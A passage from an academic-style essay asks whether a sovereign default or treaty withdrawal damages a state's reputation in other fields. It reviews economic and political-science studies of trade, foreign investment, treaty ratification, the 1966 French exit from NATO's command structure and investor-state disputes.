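Guzman agrees that separate reputations are plausible but denies that they make reputation unimportant. He was answering the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who had cited Downs and Jones as a reason for scepticism. If only conduct in trade affects a state's reputation in trade, each breach there does more damage to that reputation. A state with much to gain from future trade agreements then has a stronger reason to comply than it would if its conduct in other fields also affected its reputation there. Its reason to comply is weaker in a field where it expects to gain little. Guzman doubts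 that the separation is ever complete, and in this essay he leaves the extent of spillover open.

His reply works for trade treaties but not for sovereign debt. Bulow and Rogoff showed that a government risking only its reputation with lenders can still default and save the money abroad.

### Whose reputation is it?

Both sides of this debate usually treat a state as if it were one long-lived person. Brewster objects that temporary governments decide whether to comply. A government that expects to leave office in two years will count the damage it suffers before then and may ignore what happens in later decades. An American president might care more about the country's reputation in the first year of a term than in a re-election year. So the government in power might gain from a default even if it cost the country far more in lost investment than it saved.

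Foreign partners can see when a government changes, and may not blame the new one for what the old one did. Brewster discusses the damage that many commentators think George W. Bush's administration did to America's reputation by violating the Geneva Conventions at Guantanamo Bay. How easily a successor could repair it depends on what foreigners think caused the violation. If they blame the administration's views, a president with different views can restore trust fairly quickly. If they blame the voters, repair may take several elections. If they think the American constitution gives presidents too much discretion in wartime, repair may require a constitutional change or a long record of restraint.

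This creates a dilemma for the general-reputation argument. A new government can escape a reputation that belonged only to its predecessor. But if the reputation belongs to the state and rests on lasting institutions, no single government can change it much, so concern for it gives a government little reason to pay.

Brewster also doubts that a breach always makes a state look less reliable in other fields. Suppose voters elect a Green party, which breaks a trade agreement that restricts environmental regulation. Other governments might reasonably expect it to keep environmental treaties more faithfully than its predecessor did, because they have learned about its priorities rather than its honesty.

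Defenders of a broader reputation reply that outsiders seldom know enough to make these distinctions. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, argues that foreign politics are hard to read, so a change of government will rarely restore trust unless better conduct follows. He also draws on the political scientist Jonathan Mercer, who applied findings from social psychology to relations between states. People tend to attribute an unwelcome act to the other side's character and a welcome one to circumstances. A government with a good excuse for a breach might therefore still look untrustworthy.

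This reply seems weakest for debt. Blandford is writing about military threats, and he accepts that investors differ because they have financial data and can spread their money across many countries. He cites Tomz's finding that lenders interpret a state's repayment record in a largely rational way. Mercer's work doesn't clearly favour a general reputation either. Downs and Jones quote his conclusion that neither American nor Soviet leaders seemed to expect behaviour in one area to carry over to another.

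Brewster's objection that Guzman's theory can explain any outcome after the fact is harder to answer. In 2002 the Bush administration raised steel tariffs in violation of world trade rules. Using the theory, one could argue that this damaged the credibility of American promises on every subject for years, or that it affected only trade in a few politically sensitive goods. Downs and Jones at least say in advance which partners should react, although applying their conditions requires judging how much a state values each agreement.

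### Bad faith or a weak economy?

All these writers treat a breach as information about a state's reliability, but a default can also give information about the state's economy. Sandleris (2008), in *Sovereign defaults*, shows that this information about the economy can by itself give a government a reason to repay, in a model without sanctions or reputation where the government deals with its lenders only once.

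In the version Sandleris (2016) sets out in *The Costs of Sovereign Default*, the government knows something about the country's prospects that foreign investors don't. The investors watch whether it repays its debt, revise their estimate of those prospects, and then decide how much to invest. The country keeps a share of what their investments produce, so it always benefits from more investment. It gains more when prospects are good because capital is then more productive.

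Suppose a country attracts more investment if its prospects look good than if they look bad, and that the extra investment is worth 30 to a country whose prospects are good but only 10 to one whose prospects are bad. If each owes 20, the first gains by repaying and the second gains by defaulting. Investors who see a default can therefore infer that prospects are bad, and they invest less. If the debt were small enough, both governments would repay, because hiding bad prospects would be worth more than the debt. A government couldn't get the same result by announcing that its prospects were good, because one with bad prospects would make the same announcement.

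Sandleris gives the example of Brazil in 2002, when investors feared what Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva would do as president. Between January and the October elections, the stock market lost a third of its value, and the currency fell sharply. Once elected, Lula made a costly fiscal adjustment and kept paying the debt. Sandleris interprets this as a signal to businesses as well as lenders, though he acknowledges other explanations.

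The example also shows how hard it is to separate bad faith from a weak economy. Investors doubted that Lula's party could run the country competently and worried about its attitude to property rights. Sandleris deliberately counts both concerns as fundamentals, a term that can include a government's willingness to respect property or fight corruption. An investor who learns from a default that the government has little respect for property has lost trust in its promises, while one who learns only that the economy is weak has not. Sandleris thinks Cole and Kehoe missed the more direct role of information by concentrating on reputation. His model explains why a default might drive investors away, but not which of these two things they learned from it.

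### How far would trust fall?

The dispute over whether a state has one reputation or several is partly about how common certain types of state are. A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a country's treaty partners think it could be one of three types: one that keeps all its promises, one that keeps its treaties but not its debts, or one that keeps none of its promises. Suppose also that the first type never defaults and the other two always do when they get the chance.

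| What partners believe at first | Keeps all promises | Keeps only treaties | Keeps nothing | Chance it keeps a treaty, before default | Chance it keeps a treaty, after default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective keepers are common | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Selective keepers are rare | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.1 |

In the first row, partners initially put the chance that the country will keep a treaty at 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A default rules out the type that keeps all its promises. The other two types have a combined probability of 0.5, of which 0.4 belongs to the type that keeps treaties, so the chance falls to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The same calculation for the second row gives a fall from 0.55 to 0.1.

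Partners in both rows start out thinking it equally likely that the country is completely honest, and they see the same default. They react differently because those in the first row can easily imagine a state that cheats its lenders but keeps its treaties. Suppose a government signs a treaty whenever it thinks the country is more likely than not to keep it. In the first row it would still sign after the default, so there is no reputational spillover in the strict sense, even though trust has fallen a little. In the second row it would have signed before the default but would refuse afterwards. If there were no selective keepers, as in Cole and Kehoe's simplest case, the chance of the country keeping the treaty would fall to zero.

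Assuming that honest states never default exaggerates the damage. If one in five honest states would default in a severe slump, the chance after a default would be about 0.83 in the first row and 0.25 in the second. An election could undo all the damage if partners judged the new government afresh, as Brewster suggests they might.

A country's record in other fields also affects which row is closer to the truth. If a state has kept burdensome treaties for decades, its partners may think there is only a 1 percent chance that it is the type that keeps nothing. If they also see an even chance that it is completely honest, a default would lower their estimate of the chance that it will keep the next treaty from 99 to 98 percent. Partners of a state that signed its first treaty last year have much less reason to rule out the worst type, so the same default could make them lose most of their trust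 in it.

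## Do trade and investment fall after default because trust is lost?

A default might lower foreigners' opinion of a government without changing what they do. The general-reputation argument holds only if some of them stop trading or investing, including some who lost nothing in the default. Trade and investment figures show who stopped but not why, so economists have looked for patterns that would differ depending on the reason.

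The most useful comparison is between a debtor's trade with the creditors it renegotiated with and its trade with other countries. *One Reason Countries Pay their Debts* (Rose, 2002) gives the example of Albania, which in 1993 renegotiated its debts to Austria but not to Australia, to which it owed little or nothing. If Austria wanted to punish Albania, trade between the two would fall, while Albania's trade with Australia would hold steady or even grow as business moved there. If the renegotiation made Albania look unreliable to everyone, Australian companies would also be warier of trading with it. But a recession would have much the same effect, because Albanians with less money would buy less from both countries.

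| Reason for the losses | Dealings with creditor countries | Dealings with other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Creditors impose a penalty | Fall | Hold steady, or rise as business moves there |
| Everyone loses trust | Fall | Fall |
| Recession | Fall | Fall |
| Banks and insurers stop covering trade | Fall | Fall, perhaps by less |

If countries that lost nothing keep trading and investing as before, a general loss of trust is unlikely. If they cut back, distrust is only one possible reason. The comparison groups countries by what they lost, not by their motives, so an Austrian company that stays away might be doing so because it distrusts Albania rather than to punish it. The last column matters most for Cole and Kehoe's argument, because the oil company in their example had lent the government nothing.

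### Trade with creditors and with everyone else

To make this comparison, researchers need to know which countries a government failed to pay. Many use the records of the Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments that renegotiates what other governments owe them. The records name the creditors in each deal, but they leave out debts to private bondholders, and the negotiated delays they cover are much milder than repudiation. Rose used only "classic" deals, in which creditors agreed to wait longer for their money but did not intend to forgive any of it.

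His data cover trade among 217 countries and territories from 1948 to 1997. He used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size, income, distance apart and factors such as a shared language or currency. After a renegotiation, trade between a debtor and its creditors was about 8 percent lower than expected each year for about fifteen years, a total loss of about one year's trade. The estimate allows for International Monetary Fund (IMF) loan programmes, which accompany most Paris Club deals.

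How long the effect lasts is less certain. When Rose left out the 1990s, the total loss shrank by about three quarters on one of his two methods, and he could no longer distinguish it from zero.

Rose also looked at countries in Australia's position. In the year of a renegotiation, their trade with the debtor was about 15 percent lower than expected by one method and more than 20 percent lower by the other. Their trade recovered within two to five years, while creditors' trade with the debtor stayed low. Rose took this difference as indirect support for deliberate punishment, though he acknowledged that he had not separated punishment from a shortage of trade credit. The early fall in their trade is harder to explain as a penalty, since these countries had little or nothing to punish.

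Martinez and Sandleris (2011), in *Is it punishment?*, tested more directly whether creditors punish defaulters. They estimated how far a defaulter's trade fell with all countries, and then whether it fell further with its creditors. According to Sandleris, total trade was lower by about 3.2 percent a year in the first five years, an accumulated loss of almost 16 percent. Most of this loss was in trade with countries that weren't creditors, and trade with creditors did not fall significantly more. Martinez and Sandleris also found little sign that the major creditor countries acted together against defaulters.

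To see how two such studies can disagree, suppose trade falls by 8 percent with creditors and 6 percent with everyone else. A researcher who measures only the fall with creditors will report a loss of about 8 percent. One who first subtracts the general fall will attribute only 2 percentage points to being a creditor, which may be too small to distinguish from chance. Rose's main estimate measures only the fall with creditors, so it can't show that they behaved differently from anyone else. His separate check on other countries suggests a difference, but only after the first few years.

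A general loss of trust would produce the result Martinez and Sandleris found, but Sandleris treats it as only one possible explanation. The default might instead have reduced trade by damaging domestic banks, or trouble in the country's export industries might have caused both the default and the fall in trade.

Trade in goods is also a poor measure of distrust in a government. An Australian who buys Albanian shoes relies on the manufacturer to deliver them, and relies little on the Albanian government's promises. Those promises matter more to an Australian who sells to Albania on credit, who may worry that the government will stop customers from buying the foreign currency they need to pay.

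### Recession and trade credit

Default and recession go closely together. In Sandleris's figures for 76 defaults between 1980 and 2010, economic growth averaged 3.1 percent three years before a default, 1.1 percent the year before, −0.5 percent in the year itself and 3.5 percent two years later. A slowdown this short could explain much of a brief loss of trade, but it can't explain one lasting fifteen years. Gravity models account for changes in national income, but they may miss other parts of a crisis, such as bank failures or a collapsing currency.

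Trade credit is harder to separate from punishment or distrust. Most exporters ship their goods before the customer pays, and they depend on banks and insurers to cover the risk. The Paris Club leaves short-term debts out of its deals because renegotiating them could disrupt a debtor's trade. Rose thought a shortage of credit would affect all of a defaulter's trading partners alike, so he took the longer fall in trade with creditors as a sign of punishment.

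Government agencies, including the Export-Import Bank of the United States and its British counterpart, provide some export credit insurance and set limits or charges for each country. An agency has more reason than others to reduce cover for a defaulting country if that country owes money to the agency's own government. The defaulter's trade could then fall most with its creditor countries, even if nobody ordered a trade sanction. The agency might be pressing for repayment, or it might doubt that the defaulter will let importers pay their bills.

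More recently, Asonuma, Chamon and colleagues (2025) examined imports and exports separately in *Trade Dynamics in Sovereign Debt Crises*. They found that imports fall sharply around debt restructurings, while the effect on exports is ambiguous. Imports fall much further when a government has already missed payments than when it renegotiates in time to avoid a default, yet exports tend to be higher after missed payments. They link this pattern to the need for a larger external adjustment, because a country that can no longer borrow abroad has to import less or export more.

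Rose had found that imports and exports both fell after default, exports somewhat more. If the newer result is right, foreigners keep buying from countries in default, and these countries mainly struggle to pay for imports. This seems closer to a shortage of finance than to a general refusal to deal with them, although lenders' distrust may have caused the shortage.

### Investment from creditor countries

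Foreign direct investment, in which a company builds or buys a business abroad, is a better test of whether a default makes people distrust the government. Like Cole and Kehoe's oil company, the investor has to rely on the government's word.

Fuentes and Saravia (2006), in *Sovereign Defaulters*, combined Paris Club records with data on investment between pairs of countries from 1980 to 2003. They controlled for factors including the host country's income, inflation and quality of government, and whether it was in a currency crisis or a slump. When they treated all investing countries alike, a default reduced investment from each country by about 0.05 percent of the defaulter's national income.

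When Fuentes and Saravia separated creditor countries from the rest, they found that the fall in investment came entirely from creditors. Investment from a creditor country dropped by about 0.07 percent of the defaulter's national income, as much as the average flow between two countries in the data. If anything, investment from other countries rose. They conclude that a defaulter loses its reputation only with the countries it failed to pay.

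The average flow is misleading because a few large flows raise it. Sandleris notes that the median flow was only 0.001 percent. Most countries therefore had little investment to withdraw, and a few big investors may account for much of the result.

Even so, this is a serious problem for Cole and Kehoe. Companies from countries that lost nothing are like their oil company, and on this evidence they did not leave. Some distrust could still be hidden in the figures if these companies took over opportunities that companies from creditor countries had given up. The defaults were also mild. As Guzman's account of expected breaches suggests, investors may learn little from a government that negotiates a delay in the middle of a crisis. An outright repudiation might frighten them much more.

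The reason companies from creditor countries stayed away is less obvious, since the defaulter owed the money to their governments rather than to them. Investment fell only slightly more when the renegotiated debt was larger. An increase in that debt of 1.85 percent of national income, a typical variation in the data, reduced investment from each country by only 0.005 percent. This is evidence against punishment by creditor governments, which might be expected to penalise larger debts more heavily. The evidence is weak, because the records don't show how much each creditor was owed or eventually lost.

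Fuentes and Saravia also checked whether creditor countries blocked investment by defaulters and found no sign of it, though they had little data on investment by poorer countries. The result fits Bulow and Rogoff's assumption that a government can still invest abroad after it defaults.

Private companies in a defaulting country may have trouble borrowing even if they have always paid their own debts. Sandleris describes research by Carlos Arteta and Galina Hale, who found that foreign lending to such companies fell by more than 20 percent during debt renegotiations and stayed low for more than two years after an agreement. It fell less when the government settled with banks than when it settled with other governments, and did not fall at all after voluntary debt swaps. Lenders might have taken a voluntary swap as a sign of good faith, but a government that can arrange one is probably in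 less trouble to begin with, so its companies may also be safer borrowers.

### Did creditors impose sanctions?

If creditor governments restricted trade to punish default, there should be some record of it. Eberhardt (2021) recounts in *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default* that Tomz searched tens of thousands of newspaper clippings that a British bondholders' organisation had collected between 1870 and 1914, and found almost no mention of sanctions.

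Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier reached a different conclusion about the same period. They estimate that defaulters had about a one in three chance of facing "supersanctions", their term for penalties that included military action and the seizure of a country's customs revenue. For example, the United States took over the Dominican Republic's customs in 1905. Newspapers may also have missed threats that diplomats made in private. The dispute is therefore partly about evidence and partly about how often a penalty has to occur before governments take it into account.

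Researchers disagree less about recent decades. Sandleris counts 116 defaults on private creditors and 269 on official ones over about thirty years, and says it is hard to find a single case of a creditor country openly imposing substantial trade sanctions. Rose reports that fewer than 1 percent of all trade sanctions coincided with a Paris Club agreement.

Creditors could restrict trade secretly, but that makes less sense. A creditor that restricts trade hurts its own companies, so it needs something in return. In one of Rose's models, it accepts the loss because other debtors see the punishment and decide to pay. A secret restriction can't deter those debtors, though it might still persuade the defaulter to pay next time.

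Tomz's findings weaken one alternative to the reputational explanation, but they don't show that distrust spreads beyond lending. In his theory, lenders use a government's record to judge whether it pays reliably, pays only in good times, or often fails to pay even then. This is a partial reputation, limited to lending, and on Bulow and Rogoff's argument it should not have been enough to make governments pay.

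### How long do the losses last?

In Cole and Kehoe's model where the government may be honest, a single default permanently ruins the government's reputation. Real governments recover faster. Sandleris cites Eduardo Borensztein and Ugo Panizza, who studied 31 emerging economies from 1997 to 2004 and found that governments paid about 4 percentage points more in interest in the year after a default than in calm periods. The extra cost fell to 2.5 points in the second year, when it was no longer statistically significant, and then disappeared.

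Not all lenders leave after a default, either. In *Beyond Market Exclusion*, Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025) examined 54,881 loans and bonds from private foreign creditors to 120 developing and emerging economies since 1970. Governments almost always kept some access to credit, even in years of outright default, but they relied on a narrower set of creditors. The simplest version of Cole and Kehoe's model assumes that every oil company would refuse to deal with a government in default, which seems unlikely if some lenders still will. A default could still be costly if it drives away enough oil companies.

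The short recovery fits more easily with models in which the type of government can change, such as Amador and Phelan's. It also fits the much simpler explanation that lenders charge more while the economy is weak and less once it recovers.

Politicians may have more to fear from default than their countries do. Eberhardt cites Borensztein and Panizza's finding that ruling parties lost votes at the next election after 18 of 19 defaults between 1980 and 2003. In the median case, they lost about half their previous vote share. Voters may have been angry about the economic crisis rather than the default itself. But a finance minister who expects to lose office after a default has a strong reason to keep paying, whatever foreign investors would think.

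### Which explanation best predicts default?

Eberhardt approached the problem from the other direction. Instead of measuring what happens after a default, he tested which conditions predict one, using data on 102 developing countries and 141 debt crises between 1970 and 2015. He compared four explanations: reputation, punishment, domestic politics and the spread of crises from one country to another. (He calls the last of these "spillovers", but it has nothing to do with reputational spillover.)

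Reputation and the spread of crises had the largest effects. Eberhardt measured the threat of punishment mainly by a country's trade costs, assuming that governments with higher costs would have more to fear from further obstacles to trade. Trade costs did not significantly improve his predictions. But they are a rather indirect measure, so this is only weak evidence that governments don't fear punishment.

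He measured reputation by the share of years since 1950 that a country had spent in default and the time since its last default. Both describe the country's record as a borrower, so they can't show whether a default harms its reputation with investors or treaty partners.

The direction of the main result is also surprising, since governments that had spent more years in default were less likely to enter a new crisis. Eberhardt thinks a bad reputation disciplines them, but lenders may simply have given them less money, leaving them with less debt to default on. Some of the effect could be a statistical artefact, because his method compares each country with its own average, and a country has no years in default until it first defaults. Most of the crises he counts qualify because a country needed an exceptionally large IMF loan, which is different from breaking a promise.

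### Argentina after 2001

Argentina's default at the end of 2001 came during a deep economic crisis. A run on the banks had begun, partly because they held so much government debt. Imports collapsed between 2000 and 2002, so some of the fall came before the default.

Foreign companies soon had direct reasons to distrust Argentina's government. Early in 2002, it converted utility companies' prices from dollars to pesos, just as the peso was losing most of its value. A foreign gas company that then decided not to invest could have been reacting to how the government treated gas companies rather than to the unpaid bonds. It is similarly hard to separate these explanations for Peru in 1985.

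Fuentes and Saravia quote a September 2006 article in the Argentine newspaper *La Nación* that gives a more specific reason for lost investment. Diplomats told the newspaper that companies from their countries couldn't invest in Argentina because they couldn't get insurance while its Paris Club debts remained unpaid. On this account, the companies were willing to invest. Fuentes and Saravia left Argentina out of their analysis because it had not yet reached an agreement with the Paris Club, but trouble getting insurance would help explain why only investment from creditor countries fell in their data.

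In March 2012 President Barack Obama suspended Argentina from the Generalized System of Preferences, a programme under which the United States charges low or no tariffs on many goods from developing countries. He said Argentina had not acted in good faith in enforcing arbitration awards to American companies. The awards were compensation for the treatment of foreign investors, and were separate from the bonds on which Argentina had defaulted.

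The suspension was a deliberate penalty. American law required countries to respect such awards in order to get the low tariffs, so the president did not need to judge whether Argentina would keep its other promises. The United States also did not rely on the Argentine government's word when it let in Argentine goods at a lower tariff. Argentine exporters lost the lower tariff because their government had not paid, even if their American customers trusted them as much as before.

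## Do broken commitments cost a state agreements in other fields?

Treaties can be more direct evidence of trust between governments than trade figures, because governments themselves decide whether to sign them. If a default damaged a state's general reputation, other governments, including those it owed nothing, should become less willing to sign treaties and form alliances with it. No study appears to have measured whether they do. The nearest evidence comes from states that left treaties, faced claims from foreign investors or let down their allies.

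Research on debt and alliances has asked different questions from this one. *Tightening the Belt* (2013) reports that states that have trouble borrowing are more likely to form alliances than states with affordable credit, because allies can replace some of the military strength that the borrowers can't pay for. If poor credit made a state an unwelcome ally, such states might be expected to form fewer alliances. But a state can have trouble borrowing without having defaulted, and a state in great need of allies may find some even if most governments distrust it.

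Silva-Buston, Valenzuela and Zer (2024), in *The Geoeconomics of International Political Relations and Sovereign Defaults*, tested whether good relations with other countries prevent default. They scored 152 countries on their alliances, military conflicts, diplomatic missions and memberships of international organisations since the 1880s. High-scoring countries had an average default rate of 14 percent, against 19 percent for low-scoring ones. Researchers who find that defaulters have few allies therefore need to check whether they had more before the default. American support may have the opposite effect. Ferry and Shea (2025), in *Crises and Consequences*, argue that it gives governments a financial cushion, which encourages risky behaviour and makes default more likely.

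At least one sovereign default has harmed diplomatic relations. In 1934 Britain stopped paying its First World War debts to the United States. *The UK's unpaid war debts to the United States, 1917-1980* (Gill, 2018) puts these debts at more than $4 billion. Britain never repudiated the debt and the United States never forgave it, as Harris notes in a review of Gill's book *The Long Shadow of Default*. The book describes how memories of the default limited cooperation between the two countries before and after the Second World War, though they still fought that war as allies. But the United States was the creditor, so it had a grievance whether or not it trusted Britain's other promises.

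### Leaving a treaty

The most extensive evidence on treaties comes from Schmidt's *Damaged Relations*, which studies what happens when one state leaves an agreement that still binds the other members. Schmidt used 2,579 agreements among three or more states between 1945 and 2010, taken from the United Nations' public register of treaties. States left in this way 572 times. Because one departure often leads to others, he concentrated on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave.

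For each year, he then counted the treaties each other state ratified that the departing state had already joined. In 1975, for instance, Canada ratified four treaties to which the United States already belonged. If governments became less willing to deal with the departing state, this number should fall. It is a rough measure of trust, since a government that joins a treaty with eighty members may not care much about any one member.

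Schmidt compared each member of the abandoned treaty with up to five states that had never belonged to it but were similar in power, democracy, and past trade and treaty-making with the departing state. Withdrawal is public, so if it harmed a state's general reputation, both groups should cooperate less with that state afterwards. If relations had already worsened for other reasons, cooperation should start falling before the withdrawal.

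Only the remaining members ratified fewer treaties with the departing state. In the seven years from the departure, their ratifications with it fell by 7.9 percent relative to non-members, with no consistent sign of a fall beforehand. For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. With a different statistical method, Schmidt found a fall of only 2 to 3 percent and no clear effect before 1980.

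The 7.9 percent figure leaves out any loss of trust that members and non-members shared, so Schmidt also checked whether non-members ratified fewer treaties with the departing state than before. He found no significant change, but this check had no comparison group, and he advises caution. If treaty-making would otherwise have grown, distrust could have slowed it without reducing the number of ratifications.

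### Resentment or distrust?

This is weaker evidence than it first appears against Cole and Kehoe's argument, in which the oil company is an outsider to the loan, because almost all the departures were lawful. Treaties often specify how a member can leave, and only 2 of the 222 departures broke those terms. Britain gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees, and China left the International Rice Commission without the required six months' notice.

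Other governments might see a lawful withdrawal as a sign that a state follows the rules. A new landlord would similarly have little reason to worry about a tenant who gave proper notice at their last home, compared with one who stopped paying rent. The register also omits states that stop complying without announcing that they have left. Those cases are closer to default and more likely to alarm outsiders, so without them it is hard to draw conclusions about general reputation from how calmly outsiders react to recorded withdrawals.

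The reason the remaining members reacted is also open to dispute. Schmidt thinks withdrawal damages relationships, because members see a state abandon an obligation they share and then have to defend the treaty in public. They may also lose money or security. He found larger effects when a major power left, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when it was the founding document of an international organisation. News of these departures would be harder to miss than news of a departure from a small, obscure treaty, so it is unlikely that outsiders failed to react only because they hadn't heard.

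Members could also have learned something that outsiders did not, such as whether the departing state had negotiated honestly before it left. Their reaction might then include real distrust, but only among those who had dealt with the state directly. Schmidt found only weak evidence of wider damage. Non-members ratified slightly fewer treaties with major powers that had left one. There is also some evidence that non-members ratified fewer environmental and human rights treaties with states that had left an economic or security treaty, but it appears only when he includes data from more than six years after the departure.

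Schmidt found about the same fall whether or not the departing state changed its leader within six years, which gives little support to Brewster's suggestion that a new government can shed its predecessor's reputation. Members may have blamed the state rather than the leader, or their resentment may have lasted after the leader who caused it left office.

### From one field to another

Schmidt grouped economic treaties with security treaties, and environmental treaties with human rights treaties, to test whether leaving a treaty in one group reduced cooperation in the other. When a state left an economic or security treaty, the remaining members also ratified fewer environmental and human rights treaties with that state. Leaving an environmental or human rights treaty had a weaker effect on economic and security cooperation, and some of that decline began before the state left. Schmidt knew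 of no earlier statistical evidence that ending a commitment in one field affects cooperation in another.

He attributes the difference to how the harm is distributed. A state that leaves a trade agreement can raise tariffs against the remaining members, while one that leaves a climate treaty spreads the harm across the world. Members that suffer a direct loss have more reason to retaliate, including in other fields.

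Some treaties belonged to both groups, because the United Nations gives many treaties several subject labels and Schmidt counted some labels, such as mining, as both economic and environmental. When he removed these treaties, the effects across fields became smaller. His grouping also can't show whether a state that leaves a trade agreement loses military allies, because trade and security are in the same group. Of the 222 departures, 121 were from economic treaties and only nine from security treaties.

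In Schmidt's follow-up study, withdrawal led the remaining members to reform the abandoned treaty more often, but it reduced reforms in similar treaties with comparable members. The second effect was larger. The damage again spread to other agreements among much the same states. That is a spillover by Cole and Kehoe's loose definition, but it may not be by a strict one, because the members had a grievance of their own that could affect the next negotiation.

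### France and NATO in 1966

Schmidt's main historical case shows how grievance and distrust can mix. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France would leave the treaty that gave NATO forces a legal basis to be there. France remained in the alliance, but NATO had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels, and the American defence secretary put the cost of leaving France at $175 million to $275 million.

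De Gaulle's move can't have surprised anyone much, since he had said in 1958 that he would quit NATO if he governed France, and the other members had been preparing since the summer of 1965. On Guzman's account of reputation, such an expected move should have done little damage. President Lyndon Johnson's administration also told American diplomats to avoid recriminations and reprisals.

American officials were angry anyway. When de Gaulle said that American troops must leave France, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked whether that included "the dead Americans in military cemeteries". In April, senior American officials decided to press West Germany to propose terms for the French troops stationed there that France would not accept. Schmidt interprets this as punishment. If so, it would resemble the foreign bank's refusal to finance a mine because the bonds it holds are unpaid.

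The reaction of Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador to France, looks more like distrust. He had urged his colleagues to be polite before the withdrawal, but afterwards he concluded that de Gaulle had been negotiating over NATO in bad faith since 1958, and he began to recommend retribution.

States outside NATO reacted differently. Schmidt searched *The Japan Times* for March and April 1966 and found 46 articles that mentioned both France and NATO, but no statement on the crisis by a Japanese official. The Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France. These reactions aren't strong evidence that either state trusted France, because Japan had little reason to comment and the Soviet Union would have welcomed a split in NATO however unreliable it thought France was.

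From 1966, NATO members joined fewer treaties with France relative to other states, but the gap closed by 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death. Many officials had believed they could wait for him to leave office. The allies seem to have blamed de Gaulle more than France, which fits Brewster's account better than Schmidt's overall results do. Some allies also had something to gain from France's isolation. Britain, for example, used the crisis to revive its attempt to join the European Economic Community, which France belonged to.

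### Disputes with foreign investors

Withdrawal is usually lawful, so it helps to look at cases in which someone accuses a government of breaking its word. Many arise under bilateral investment treaties, which let a company from one country take the other country's government to international arbitration if it believes that government has, for instance, seized its property or broken a contract.

Burzo (2019), in *Reputation and Dispute Settlement in International Investment Agreements*, reviews three studies of how investment changes after such claims. Todd Allee and Clint Peinhardt found that a country's total foreign investment from 1984 to 2006 rose with each additional treaty but fell with each additional claim and with each claim the government lost. Because they used totals, they couldn't tell which investors stayed away.

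Rachel Wellhausen found that an arbitration claim against a government reduced investment only from the home country of the company that brought it. She also found that governments with investors from many countries were more likely to break contracts, presumably because each breach would offend only a few of them. Emma Aisbett and colleagues found that, between 1990 and 2008, an investment treaty attracted more investment from the partner country only if the host government had never faced a claim.

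Fuentes and Saravia found the same pattern after debt renegotiations, when only companies from creditor countries cut their investment. Wellhausen's result is in one way stronger evidence against the general-reputation argument, because both the breach and the reaction concern foreign investment. If distrust does not spread from a French company to a Japanese one in the same field, it seems less likely to spread from a bank to a defence ministry.

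This pattern could arise even if investors care about a government's reliability, because they may pay attention to the cases closest to their own. Burzo points out that each treaty covers one pair of countries and may have its own rules, so a French company learns most from cases under the treaty with France. Companies from the same country are also more likely to share information.

Claims are also an imperfect record of broken promises. Legal fees averaged more than $5 million for each side between 2011 and 2015, so a company that files a claim probably believes it has been wronged. But the government might win or settle, and Burzo proposes that either outcome could improve its reputation. *Do Investor–State Disputes (Still) Harm FDI?* (Kerner and Pelc, 2022) argues that claims have become less informative. Companies now bring many more of them, fewer succeed, and a growing share allege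 indirect expropriation or a failure to provide "fair and equitable treatment", a standard that leaves much room for argument.

### Unreliable allies and tough leaders

Research on alliances puts more weight on what governments learn from promises broken to others. Mark Crescenzi and colleagues, according to Schmidt, argued in 2012 that a government judges a possible ally partly by how that state has treated comparable states with similar foreign policies. On this view, Belgium would learn more from a promise broken to the Netherlands than from one broken to a distant country with different interests. Schmidt agrees that such inferences are possible but thinks a state's own experience matters more. Even if unreliable allies struggle to find new ones, this would show only a partial reputation, since the old and new promises both concern military help.

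Experiments can test for spillovers between less closely related fields. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, tested whether a leader's conduct at home changes what people expect of that leader abroad. Their opening example is Ronald Reagan's 1981 decision to fire 11,345 striking air traffic controllers. The dispute had nothing to do with foreign policy, but an aide to the Speaker of the House reported that Soviet officials were impressed.

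Goldfien and colleagues recruited 1,878 people online and told them about Arcadia, an invented country in a dispute with the United States over a sea route. Each participant read five descriptions of an Arcadian leader. The descriptions randomly varied four of the leader's domestic choices and one choice in an earlier international crisis. After each description, participants judged how likely the leader was to send the navy if the United States imposed a blockade. Because the choices varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one.

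| What the leader had done | Increase in the share who expected the leader to use force (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fought in an earlier international crisis | 26 |
| Used violence against protesters | 24 |
| Taken power in a violent coup | 11 |
| Refused to compromise on a major domestic policy | 7 |

Violence against protesters had almost the same effect as fighting in an earlier crisis, although in a second experiment no domestic choice was as informative. A controversial speech at a university had about a tenth of the effect of the violence. Participants were ordinary people rather than diplomats, but the researchers cite a comparison of 162 effects in paired experiments, in which results for elites and the public were statistically indistinguishable 88 percent of the time.

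These results show that a reputation can carry over from one field to another, but the two fields here have similar costs. A leader who orders police to attack protesters accepts that people will die, as does one who goes to war. Goldfien and colleagues predicted that a domestic choice would matter more if its costs resembled those of war and if the leader cared a great deal about the outcome. Their prediction is close to Downs and Jones's view that breaking one commitment is informative about another when the costs of the two rise and fall together.

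The experiment also measured resolve, which is a different trait from reliability. A leader who will fight whatever the consequences might still be willing to break a treaty. Someone who saw a government refuse to pay foreign banks might even think it more resolute, which could help it in a border dispute, but less honest, which could lose it an oil lease. Evidence that toughness at home affects expectations abroad therefore gives only indirect support to the claim that cheating lenders makes other partners wary.

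### American withdrawals since 2025

The second Trump administration has withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization and dozens of other agreements and bodies. Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate tested how the public reacts to such withdrawals and describe their results in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026).

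In early January 2025, before the United States announced that it would leave the Paris agreement, researchers told some Americans that experts expected a withdrawal and told others that it was unlikely or uncertain. Those who expected a withdrawal supported the agreement less. When they contacted some of the same people again after the announcement, support among Republicans had fallen by 9.3 percentage points.

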